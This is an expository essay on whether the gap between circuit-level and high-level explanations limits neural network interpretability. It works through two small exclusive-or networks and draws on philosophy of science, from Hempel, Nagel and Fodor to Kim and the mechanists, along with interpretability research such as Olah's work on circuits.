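# Whether the gap between circuit-level and high-level explanations limits neural network interpretability

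## What separates a circuit from a high-level explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a program built from many small arithmetic units. Training on examples sets the numbers inside those units, so nobody writes down the method the program uses. Researchers explain these programs at two very different scales. Sometimes they identify the units and connections that produce a behaviour. Other times they leave out the parts and describe algorithms, concepts, beliefs or goals, as when someone claims that a language model plans a poem's rhyme before writing the line.

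Explaining a network's algorithm or goal in terms of its parts has proved hard, and researchers disagree about why. There may be a limit on what anyone could ever learn about these systems. Or researchers may be asking for too much when they expect to derive the large-scale account from the small-scale one. People associate such derivations with physics, but most sciences do without them.

### Neurons, features and circuits

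A neuron in such a network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In the examples below, that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

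A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge or a dog's ear. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to represent the property incorrectly.

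A circuit would be simplest to explain if each neuron represented one feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found some neurons like this in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, and another detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no common feature. They call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

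The car detector suggests why this happens. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has neurons. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. It also helps that a space of *n* dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, though only *n* that are exactly perpendicular to one another.

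Because of superposition, many researchers now treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a wider definition: any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept's presence and causally affects its expression. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Otherwise, researchers may assume that a network is organised in whatever units their current tool can detect. The paper's warning example comes from the prefrontal cortex, where experimenters could still decode the task from population activity after excluding every neuron that was selective by itself.

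A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding circuits. One is to search for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a dataset of questions. The other is to trace the features that led to a single output for a single prompt.

Either way, testing whether something "produces" an output requires an intervention, which means changing an internal activation by hand and observing what happens to the output. Interventions are much better at showing that a part matters than at showing what it does. Hu and colleagues call these causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Silencing a certain brain region stops the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. The results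 differ because the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers delete a language model's attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, later components partly make up for the loss.

Finding a circuit and giving its components a human-readable explanation are separate tasks, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the field's work into these two. Moving from the first to the second assumes that circuits together implement algorithms that can be described, at some level, in terms humans understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among the field's informal working assumptions.

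### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for these scales comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who published it in 1982. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains his three levels. The computational level concerns which problem a system solves and why it solves that one. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The implementational level concerns the physical material that carries out the procedure, such as biological neurons or chips.

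Many procedures can solve the same problem, and many physical arrangements can carry out the same procedure. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, represents it with two many-to-one maps, one from implementation to algorithm and one from algorithm to function. Once someone has fixed these maps, two states that are identical at a lower level must be identical at every level above, but states that are identical at a higher level can differ below it. A trained network does not come with these maps, so someone has to specify them before this result applies.

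Researchers disagree about where circuits belong in this scheme. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) puts mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, because it shows how particular weights and activations realise particular functions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the steps of a mechanistic explanation at the algorithmic level. They reserve the implementation level for the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, and they think there is essentially nothing formal left to learn about these.

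The disagreement probably reflects ambiguity in what a circuit is. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a mechanistic explanation has to state *what* algorithm is running and *where* in the network each step takes place. A list of components and connections shows where the steps take place, but how much it explains about the algorithm depends on how well the components are labelled.

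### Two networks, one function

Exclusive-or is a small example that shows all of this. It takes two inputs, each 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. The example uses two networks, each with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output.

Network A: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), output = h1 − 2·h2

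Network B: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), output = h1 + h2

| Input (x1, x2) | A: hidden (h1, h2) | A: output | B: hidden (h1, h2) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

At the computational level the two are the same, because both compute exclusive-or, and a person who wants to wire a staircase needs to know nothing else. An account at this level can be right whatever mechanism carries out the computation. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly suggests that a description of human thought in symbols and rules might correctly state the problem people are solving even if the mechanism that solves it is closer to a neural network.

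The two networks differ at the algorithmic level. Network A counts the inputs that are on and holds the total in h1. Its h2 switches on only when both inputs are on, and the output is the total, minus two if h2 is on. This is how one adds two binary digits and drops the carry. Network B compares the two inputs. Its h1 holds the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, its h2 holds the amount by which x2 exceeds x1, and the output is whichever is not zero.

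The two networks' hidden layers lose different information. Network A's gives (1, 0) for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it doesn't preserve which input was on. Network B's does, but it gives (0, 0) whether both inputs are on or both are off, so a further layer that read only B's hidden neurons couldn't distinguish those two cases, whatever its weights. The statement "it computes exclusive-or" omits these differences.

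Network A has weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 going into the hidden layer, constants of 0 and −1, and weights of 1 and −2 going out. These numbers are enough to calculate the output for any input, including inputs that the exclusive-or description does not cover. They are also more specific than the algorithm, since multiplying the weights into h1 by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten changes the numbers but not the counting method. The list leaves out the counting method, which inputs matter to the user, and what a 1 stands for. The circuit here is the whole network, but in a large network, finding the few relevant weights would itself take a lot of work.

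In the last row of the table, where both inputs are 0.5, the networks' different methods produce different outputs. Network A adds the inputs, gets 1, and outputs 1. Network B computes a difference of 0 and outputs 0. Over the square of inputs between 0 and 1, the networks agree along the edges and disagree at every point inside, most of all at the centre. A tester who always set at least one input to exactly 0 or 1 would therefore never tell them apart. Barez and colleagues worry about the same problem at scale, where two models with identical test results may rely on very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

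Network B also has a counterpart in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), which builds a slightly larger network to determine whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Its first hidden layer contains B's two neurons twice, once for each pair of objects. The paper reads each pair of neurons as a single high-level variable, "these two are the same", which is true when the two activations are equal. That can only happen when both are zero. The high-level variable therefore corresponds to a relation between two neurons rather than to any single neuron.

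### Full access without understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability's position as a paradox. Researchers know every weight of the network they are studying, and they can observe every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene at any point with arbitrary precision. Yet for large networks, this knowledge does not readily lead to an understanding of the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that ordinary science starts from observations and works towards a formal description, whereas interpretability starts with the complete formal description and has to run experiments to find out what it means.

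Geiger and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the study of the mind. They note that many authors, including Marr, have argued that even if neuroscientists could record and alter brain activity without limit, good explanations of thought would still be a long way off. Researchers already have roughly this access to artificial networks, limited only by the cost of computing. Keller and Eisenmann add that a language model's objective is also known, because its developers chose it. People have therefore specified something at each of Marr's three levels, yet they still fail to predict what abilities the models develop.

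Someone who has a network's weights can compute its output for one input at a time, but understanding its behaviour means being able to say something about many inputs without computing each output. For Networks A and B, algebra is enough to get from the weights to that understanding. Two ReLU neurons have at most four on/off patterns, and the network is a linear formula within each pattern, so a reader can check everything in a few minutes. Each additional neuron can double the number of patterns.

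### Derivation, truth and grasp

The gap between circuits and high-level explanations covers at least three separate questions: whether anyone can derive the high-level account from the circuit, whether the account is true of this network, and whether people can understand it. The answers can differ. For example, a complete list of the multiplications behind one word of a language model's output is derivable and true, but people can't understand it, while the claim that Network A compares its inputs is easy to understand but false.

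Barez and colleagues list three limits: mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, the work scales poorly, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. They consider these open challenges rather than a fundamental barrier because people are working on them. They may well be right about these three, but the limits mostly concern coverage, scale and control, so their argument leaves questions of derivation, truth and grasp largely open.

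A high-level explanation of Network B can be derived from its circuit in a few steps. At most one of its hidden neurons can be above zero, so the output is the size of the difference between the inputs. For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. The derivation assumes that the inputs are always 0 or 1 and that 1 means yes. If 0 means yes for both the inputs and the output, the same weights compute "both or neither". A high-level explanation depends on linking premises like these, which the weights do not supply.

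A barrier in principle would exist if the high-level facts could vary while the low-level facts and the linking premises stayed fixed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deny that this is possible, since in their view the low-level facts define the network entirely. They do allow that low-level explanations may be difficult, or even impossible, to turn into higher-level ones, though they also call this limit surmountable. They compare it to the open question of whether thermodynamics follows from particle physics, but they don't argue that networks resemble gases. A proof that any method of finding the right links takes impossibly long as networks grow would establish a less dramatic barrier.

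If the difficulty disappeared once linking premises were allowed, it would be a product of the standard. Suppose someone requires that "computes exclusive-or" follow from the weights alone and hold for every real-valued input. Networks A and B would both fail, even though nothing about either is hidden. Which theory of explanation could justify this requirement is a question about science in general.

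An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be false about how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. The comparison explanation matches Network A's outputs on all four 0/1 inputs, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because a comparison has to treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) differently in its intermediate steps, and A's hidden layer treats them the same.

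The truth would be out of reach in principle if rival algorithms each fit the network under every possible intervention, because no experiment could then decide between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It tests a small network trained on exclusive-or. Formulas up to a set depth give 56 different ways to compute the function, and a search for just two candidates found 159 perfect minimal mappings onto the network's activations, with perfect mappings for both. This doesn't prove that no experiment could decide between the algorithms, since a stricter test might rule out most of those mappings. There is a mathematical literature on what such a test would look like.

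Some explanations that seem to compete, though, are compatible. "Count the inputs that are on" and "check whether at least one is on" both describe h1 in Network A, and we don't have to choose one as the true algorithm, because the check is the count with 1 and 2 lumped together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and these two descriptions are at different scales. The coarser scale may also be the more stable one. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which an algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components carrying it out changed.

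The remaining question is whether people can understand the concepts in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a network uses with those a person can understand. Many concepts outside the human set might still be teachable. They call a concept alien if no translation or teaching could ever make it understandable to people. If important behaviour depended on many alien concepts, interpretability would face a barrier that better tools could not remove. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that it does not. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they give no argument for either form, and that the key term, a class of minds able to explain one another, still lacks a definition.

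What "understandable" requires matters a good deal. The strong form already grants people time, notes, memory aids and good teaching. Requiring one person to hold the whole account in mind at once would be a stricter standard, which large engineering projects would also fail. Requiring explanations to use existing vocabulary is similarly strict. Olah and colleagues found neurons that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. No one had predicted these neurons, and they were confusing at first, but the explanation turned out to be simple. Such a contrast often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background, and "high-low frequency detector" is now a concept that people have. A rule that admits only concepts people already had would count this case as a failure. It is a favourable case from one vision model, picked because it worked out, so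 it is little evidence of how many concepts in a large language model could be explained as simply.

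## Which standard of explanation the gap is measured against

The gap between circuit-level and high-level explanations looks wider or narrower depending on the standard of explanation used. Requiring "computes exclusive-or" to follow deductively from a network's weights applies a standard that philosophers of science developed in the mid-twentieth century, mostly with examples from physics. Later philosophers found many problems with it. Biologists and neuroscientists rely less on deduction in their explanations and give more detail about causes.

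### Explanation as deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) begin *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* with the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. This explanation combines particular facts (a glass tube partly full of mercury, standing in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, these facts and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

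For Hempel and Oppenheim, an explanation must logically imply a description of the event, contain general laws needed for that deduction, be testable, and be true. Philosophers call this covering-law explanation. On this view, explaining an event and predicting it have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore accept that a burst tyre does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

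Scientists can explain a law in the same way, by deducing it from more general laws. Ernest Nagel extended this idea to whole theories in 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, his model says that one theory reduces to another when the first theory's laws follow logically from the second's assumptions. The two theories often use different terms, so the deduction usually also needs bridge laws to connect them.

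The usual example is a gas. Take N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L, and ignore the molecules' own size and any attraction between them. A molecule that hits one wall at speed vₓ bounces back, which transfers momentum 2mvₓ to the wall. It must cross the box and return before it hits that wall again, and this takes a time of 2L/vₓ. Its average push on the wall is therefore mvₓ²/L. Adding up the pushes of all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where V is the volume of the box and the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules. If the molecules favour no direction, ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, so

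pV = (1/3)Nm⟨v²⟩

Everything so far is mechanics, and temperature appears nowhere in it. Temperature comes from the ideal gas law, which rests on experiments with gases:

pV = NkT

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The two right-hand sides must be equal. Since a molecule's kinetic energy is ½mv²,

mean kinetic energy = (3/2)kT

At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to about 6.2×10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

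The last equation is the bridge law. With it, one can deduce the ideal gas law from mechanics. But mechanics alone did not supply the bridge law, because someone had to compare the mechanical result with a known higher-level law. A bridge law whose only merit was to make the deduction work would prove little, so Nagel also required bridge laws to be well established rather than arbitrary. This one meets that requirement because physicists can test it by measuring molecular speeds separately. For example, it implies that nitrogen molecules at 300 K have a typical (root-mean-square) speed of about 517 metres per second.

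But philosophers dispute the example. If every molecule in a box flew in the same direction at the same speed, the gas would have a mean kinetic energy but no temperature in the ordinary sense, so the deduction also needs conditions on how the speeds and directions vary. The philosopher Needham argues that once the lower-level theory includes all the necessary conditions, gas temperature does not reduce to average molecular kinetic energy.

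Nagel thought a bridge law might express a connection of meaning, a convention, or an empirical fact. In Network B, the statement "both hidden neurons are at zero when the inputs match" serves as a bridge law, linking a high-level term to the activations. If researchers may stipulate such links as they like, links are easy to find, as the many perfect mappings in the earlier exclusive-or experiment suggest. If the links are empirical claims, researchers need evidence for them beyond the fact that they fit.

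### Deductions that explain nothing

If a flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, one can deduce that the pole is ten metres tall. The deduction uses true premises and a law about light, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses both cases to argue that explanation depends on causes rather than prediction. It also argues that the ideal gas law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because the law is just a general description of that expansion.

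Neural networks offer an extreme version of the problem. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that a language model could in principle be written as a single giant mathematical function from which every output would follow. They think this formula would be useless, on its own, as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context, because it would not show which internal causes led to the behaviour. One could quibble about whether a list of weights contains "general laws" in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, but the deduction would be complete.

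### When less detail explains more

In a 1975 essay, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a board with two holes, one round and an inch across, the other an inch square. A cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could list the position of every atom in the peg and the board and calculate every path the peg might take. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The good explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and that the peg's face fits inside the square hole but, at about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, is too wide for the round one. Unlike the atomic calculation, which covers only this peg, this explanation also applies to pegs made of steel or oak.

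Jerry Fodor's "Special Sciences" (1974) turned multiple realisation into an argument against Nagel's kind of reduction. His example was Gresham's law in economics, which holds that bad money drives out good. People can pay with coins, strings of shell beads or signed cheques, which have nothing in common that would interest a physicist. A bridge law would have to link "payment" to a long, open-ended list of physical arrangements joined by "or". Fodor accepted that every individual payment is a physical event, but he doubted that such a list could appear in a law of physics. If it can't, there is no physical law for Gresham's law to reduce to. Networks A and B are the first two entries in a similar list for "computes exclusive-or".

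Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A discovery about samples of jadeite gives no reason to expect the same of nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term to use in a scientific law. Kim argued that a psychological category with physically unrelated realisations should have the same defect. The worry is a fair one for language models, because if two models "plan" by unrelated mechanisms, researchers may learn little about one from tests of when the other's planning fails. How much this matters depends on the range of cases. Anything one learns about the outputs of Network A carries over to Network B for inputs of 0 and 1, but not for inputs in between.

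Philip Anderson made a similar case about physics in "More Is Different" (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Large collections of particles behave in ways that require new concepts. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe the alternative to reconstruction as an effective theory, which predicts a system from a few coarse quantities without using the finer detail. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses pressure and total mass and ignores the position and momentum of each molecule. For them, emergence requires at least that a system has become organised in a way that makes such a compressed description possible.

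Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about applying this to language models. Averaging works for a gas because its molecules are nearly identical and follow simple rules. It may not work for a neural network, because training adjusts every weight individually to absorb structure from a huge body of text. They do think coarse descriptions of trained systems are possible, but they want anyone who claims emergence in a language model to describe both the coarse property and the local mechanism it comes from, rather than only show good performance on a test.

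Stephen Yablo's "Mental Causation" (1992) offers a way to choose the right amount of detail. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too. Since the exact shade of red didn't matter, "it was red" is a better candidate for the cause than "it was scarlet". "It was coloured" would be too coarse, since the pigeon ignores blue. Yablo called this requirement proportionality. James Woodward has developed a related idea in terms of interventions, in which variables are well chosen if changing their values changes the effect and the differences they ignore don't matter to it.

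Network A's hidden layer responds the same way to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so "exactly one input is on" is a more proportional cause than "the second input is on and the first is off". Interventions can test this and also show where the description fails. With inputs of 0.3 and 0.4, the network outputs 0.7, and counting which inputs are "on" no longer explains the output.

Beliefs and goals raise the question of whether such coarse patterns are real or only a convenient way of talking. Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) argued that a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description of the data than a complete listing. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and how many of its neighbours are live. One five-cell shape, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.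 Someone who knows this can predict, without updating a single cell, that a glider will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps, and will be right unless the glider hits something. Dennett thought that saving so much effort was often worth a few errors. He also allowed that two people could weigh errors against effort differently and see different patterns in the same data.

If attributing beliefs to a language model predicts its behaviour efficiently, by this test the behaviour has a real pattern. This does not show that the network stores each belief as a separate item that someone could find and change.

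### Kim's exclusion argument

Yablo and Woodward take it for granted that high-level properties can cause things. Kim's exclusion argument, which he set out most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), casts doubt on this. Suppose that a decision causes an arm to move. Kim combined three claims:

- **Closure:** a physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- **Distinctness:** the decision is not the same thing as any physical state.
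- **Exclusion:** an event with one sufficient cause has no second one at the same time, apart from special cases such as two bullets hitting the heart together.

If all three are true, brain activity is enough to move the arm, and the decision has nothing left to cause. The argument carries over easily to neural networks, where closure is hardly controversial because the weights, the input and any random numbers determine every output. A critic could conclude that a "plan" to rhyme never causes a line of verse, because the activations already cause it.

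Yablo replied that scarlet and red do not compete to be the cause of the pecking, since being scarlet is one way of being red. A mental state and the brain state that realises it may be related in the same way. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) argued that if a cause is something that makes a difference, exclusion can sometimes even count against the lower level. When many small changes to the neurons would have left the decision and the movement as they were, it was the decision that made the difference, not the exact neural state.

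Ned Block (2003) objected that Kim's argument proves too much. Neurons consist of molecules and molecules of particles, so causal power would drain away to the bottom level, if there is one. Kim answered that his argument concerns two properties of the same thing, and that a whole can have causal powers its parts lack, as a ten-kilogram table does. Woodward criticised the test behind the argument, which holds one possible cause fixed and varies the other. The test works for ordinary causes, but a decision cannot vary while every neuron is held fixed, so the test provides no evidence that decisions cause nothing.

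Kim's own solution was to give up the distinctness of high-level properties. On his account, we define a high-level property by its causes and effects, then find the state that fills that role in each kind of system. This is still a reduction, but it proceeds system by system and doesn't need a single bridge law that covers them all. That makes the argument much less of a problem for interpretability. If researchers found a pattern of activations in one model that played the role of a plan, both Kim and his critics could accept it as a cause. They would disagree about the metaphysics, but they would all want to know whether the pattern exists and whether changing it changes the poem.

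### Explanation in the life sciences

A physiologist explains how a heart pumps blood by describing its chambers and valves, what each does, and how they fit together. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver built a general account on cases like this in "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000). They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes from starting to finishing conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that philosophers who work on mechanisms have generally presented mechanistic explanation as an alternative to reduction.

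Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies the definition to image classifiers. The entities include neurons, filters and circuits, and the activities include the arithmetic they carry out. The process starts with an image and ends with a probability for each label. Researchers break the task into smaller functions (decomposition), find the parts that carry them out (localisation), and sometimes build a working model from those findings (recomposition). A part of a mechanism is often a mechanism itself, but the search does not have to continue down to fundamental physics. It stops at components that researchers in the field consider unproblematic.

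Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that appeared alongside them on the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this beforehand, and pointing out that the label swayed the result doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside found neurons that respond to both images and text. This finding made the mistake easy to understand, and to anticipate for other labels, without having to deduce it from the weights.

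In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend the field against the charge of reductionism on the grounds that mechanisms are nested. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in one explanation and the thing to explain in another, and neither level is more real. They also question the assumption that each network has a single correct decomposition. Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once, produce coarser or finer features depending on their settings. Many researchers see this as a failure to find the true features, but Williams and colleagues suggest judging each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

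This seems right for explanations at different scales, since a chart of the body's organs and a chart of its cells can both be accurate. It helps less when two explanations at the same scale contradict each other, as "Network A counts its inputs" and "Network A compares its inputs" do.

David Kaplan and Craver (2011) proposed a stricter test, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement. For a model to explain a phenomenon, its variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. The model can leave out a great deal, but without this correspondence it only describes the phenomenon, however well it predicts it.

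The explanation "It compares its inputs" passes this test for Network B but fails it for Network A. "It computes exclusive-or" has no internal variables to map, so by this test it describes the behavior that needs explaining. Claims about planning or belief refer to internal states, so something in the network has to correspond to those states, though it may be spread over many components.

An explanation must also cover a component's function, not only its location. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, criticise many studies for identifying a component that affects the behaviour without specifying what it does. They cite work on GPT models in which researchers could locate a fact in the middle layers, but intervening there did not guarantee editing it effectively. Similarly, neuroscientists had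 long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they made progress on what each one does only after someone had proposed the steps of the computation. Vilas and colleagues also warn that parts and functions rarely match one to one. The life-science standard therefore requires both high-level and low-level accounts, and evidence about how they fit together.

The scope of this standard is still disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some critics think mechanists insist on too much detail. Others hold that explanations in terms of goals and intentions show how a state fits into a rational order as well as a causal one. For example, "The model refused because it judged the request harmful" gives a reason for the refusal, which a list of components might not. Many mechanists hope to fit such explanations into a causal account, but nobody has settled whether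 they can.

### Circuits as a check on higher-level claims

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) instead wants circuits as a level of explanation that researchers can fall back on, because it is easy to find evidence for false claims about neural networks. He does not expect researchers to do most of their thinking at that level. Suppose a vision model has a dog-head detector. The layer just before it contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a simple classifier trained on that layer's activations can use these to detect dogs very accurately. A researcher looking for a dog-head feature in that layer would seem to find one, even if the network did not form one until the next layer.

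Olah hopes researchers can use circuits to check claims about neural networks, much as mathematicians can go back to axioms and programmers to machine instructions, though they seldom work at that level. A claim about what a small enough circuit does can be checked mathematically, as it was for Networks A and B, but such claims cover very little of a large model's behaviour. Olah expects that, with enough effort, researchers will be able to break claims about whole models down into claims about circuits, but he calls the essay's ideas extremely speculative.

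He also suggests judging a low-level theory by whether it predicts the exceptions to a higher-level one. His example is the ideal gas law, pV = NkT, which predicts that nitrogen will shrink steadily as it cools at atmospheric pressure. But at about 77 K, nitrogen turns into a liquid and takes up less than a hundredth of the space. The law doesn't predict this, but there is a hint of it in the derivation from mechanics, which assumes that molecules have no size and do not attract one another. Similarly, it is obvious from the circuits of Networks A and B that they disagree when both inputs are 0.5, but this can't be predicted from the description "computes exclusive-or".

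Olah's best example from language models is the induction head, an attention head that helps continue a repeated sequence. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely to follow the next "Mr". These heads can produce a visible bump in the curve that tracks a model's prediction error during training. Olah thinks they probably also account for a bump in the original measurements of scaling laws, which describe how error falls as models and training runs get larger. This is a real link between a small mechanism and a large-scale measurement, but researchers proposed the explanation after the bump had been measured. Predicting a new exception to the trend from circuits would be more impressive.

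Under Olah's position, an explanation need not meet the covering-law demand, but it must still be checked. People can use a high-level explanation for years before they know its mechanism, as biologists did with heredity before they knew about DNA. Knowing the mechanism gives them a reason to trust the explanation within certain limits and some idea of where those limits are.

### How much of the standard comes from physics

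The complaint that interpretability researchers have borrowed their standard from physics combines several of these arguments, and it has some historical basis. Hempel and Oppenheim say they based their account on the physical sciences, though they claim it applies elsewhere too. One of their examples is the fall in American cotton prices in the autumn of 1946, which newspapers attributed to a large speculator in New Orleans who began selling and smaller ones who followed in a panic. Hempel and Oppenheim thought this explanation relied on unstated laws about supply, demand and how people protect their money, and they called it incomplete because nobody could yet state those laws precisely. Fodor objected to holding economics and psychology to Nagel's version of this standard, and the philosophers of mechanism developed a different one for biology.

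It is less accurate about physics. Krakauer and colleagues point out that engineers don't use quantum mechanics to build a bridge, and Anderson was defending the laws of his own field, physics. Even the gas derivation depended on a law that came from experiments at the higher level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that nobody should expect reduction to unify the sciences in general any time soon, though some philosophers keep it as an ideal to pursue where possible. Physicists would have to reject much of physics if high-level claims were acceptable only after someone had deduced them from lower-level ones.

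Interpretability researchers also took much of their vocabulary from engineering and software. "Reverse engineering" a program means recovering its design from its machine code, and Rabiza quotes a 2022 remark by Olah that a network's parameters are "in some sense a binary computer program". But most machine code was compiled from source code that a programmer wrote, while a trained network never had any source code. Anyone who expects to recover something like it may be asking for more than a physicist would.

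One group does take physics as its model, but to explain something different, which is how training produces a network's weights and performance. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) proposes a "learning mechanics" named after classical and statistical mechanics. It says the theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, meaning explicit about where it breaks down. The first aim is close to Nagel's standard, since researchers may make temporary assumptions about weights, training and performance but should eventually explain them from a first-principles description of how training works.

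The programme mostly concerns the training process and its coarse statistics. One of its successes involves the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If engineers scale certain settings correctly with the network's width, the best learning rate stays almost the same as the network gets wider, so they can find it with little compute on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The mathematics behind this describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

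The paper concedes that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and it does not propose to derive a model's beliefs or goals from its weights. Its example is a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is so hard to write down that people train networks to do it instead. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and it predicts that researchers will need all three. Learning mechanics would contribute to interpretability indirectly. For example, a theory of training might show when features correspond to directions in activation space, and when a behaviour depends on only a small part of the network. So even the most physics-minded programme in the field does not set the standard that makes the gap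 look impossible to cross.

### Derivation, truth and grasp under a weaker standard

Of the three questions about the gap, a weaker standard mostly removes only the one about derivation. Under that standard, researchers do not have to deduce "plans a rhyme" from weights alone, just as Putnam did not have to deduce the peg's behaviour from its atoms. They still have to state which internal states they are linking to the high-level terms and give evidence for the link. A full derivation is still worth having where one is available, as it is for Network B, because it shows for which inputs the explanation holds.

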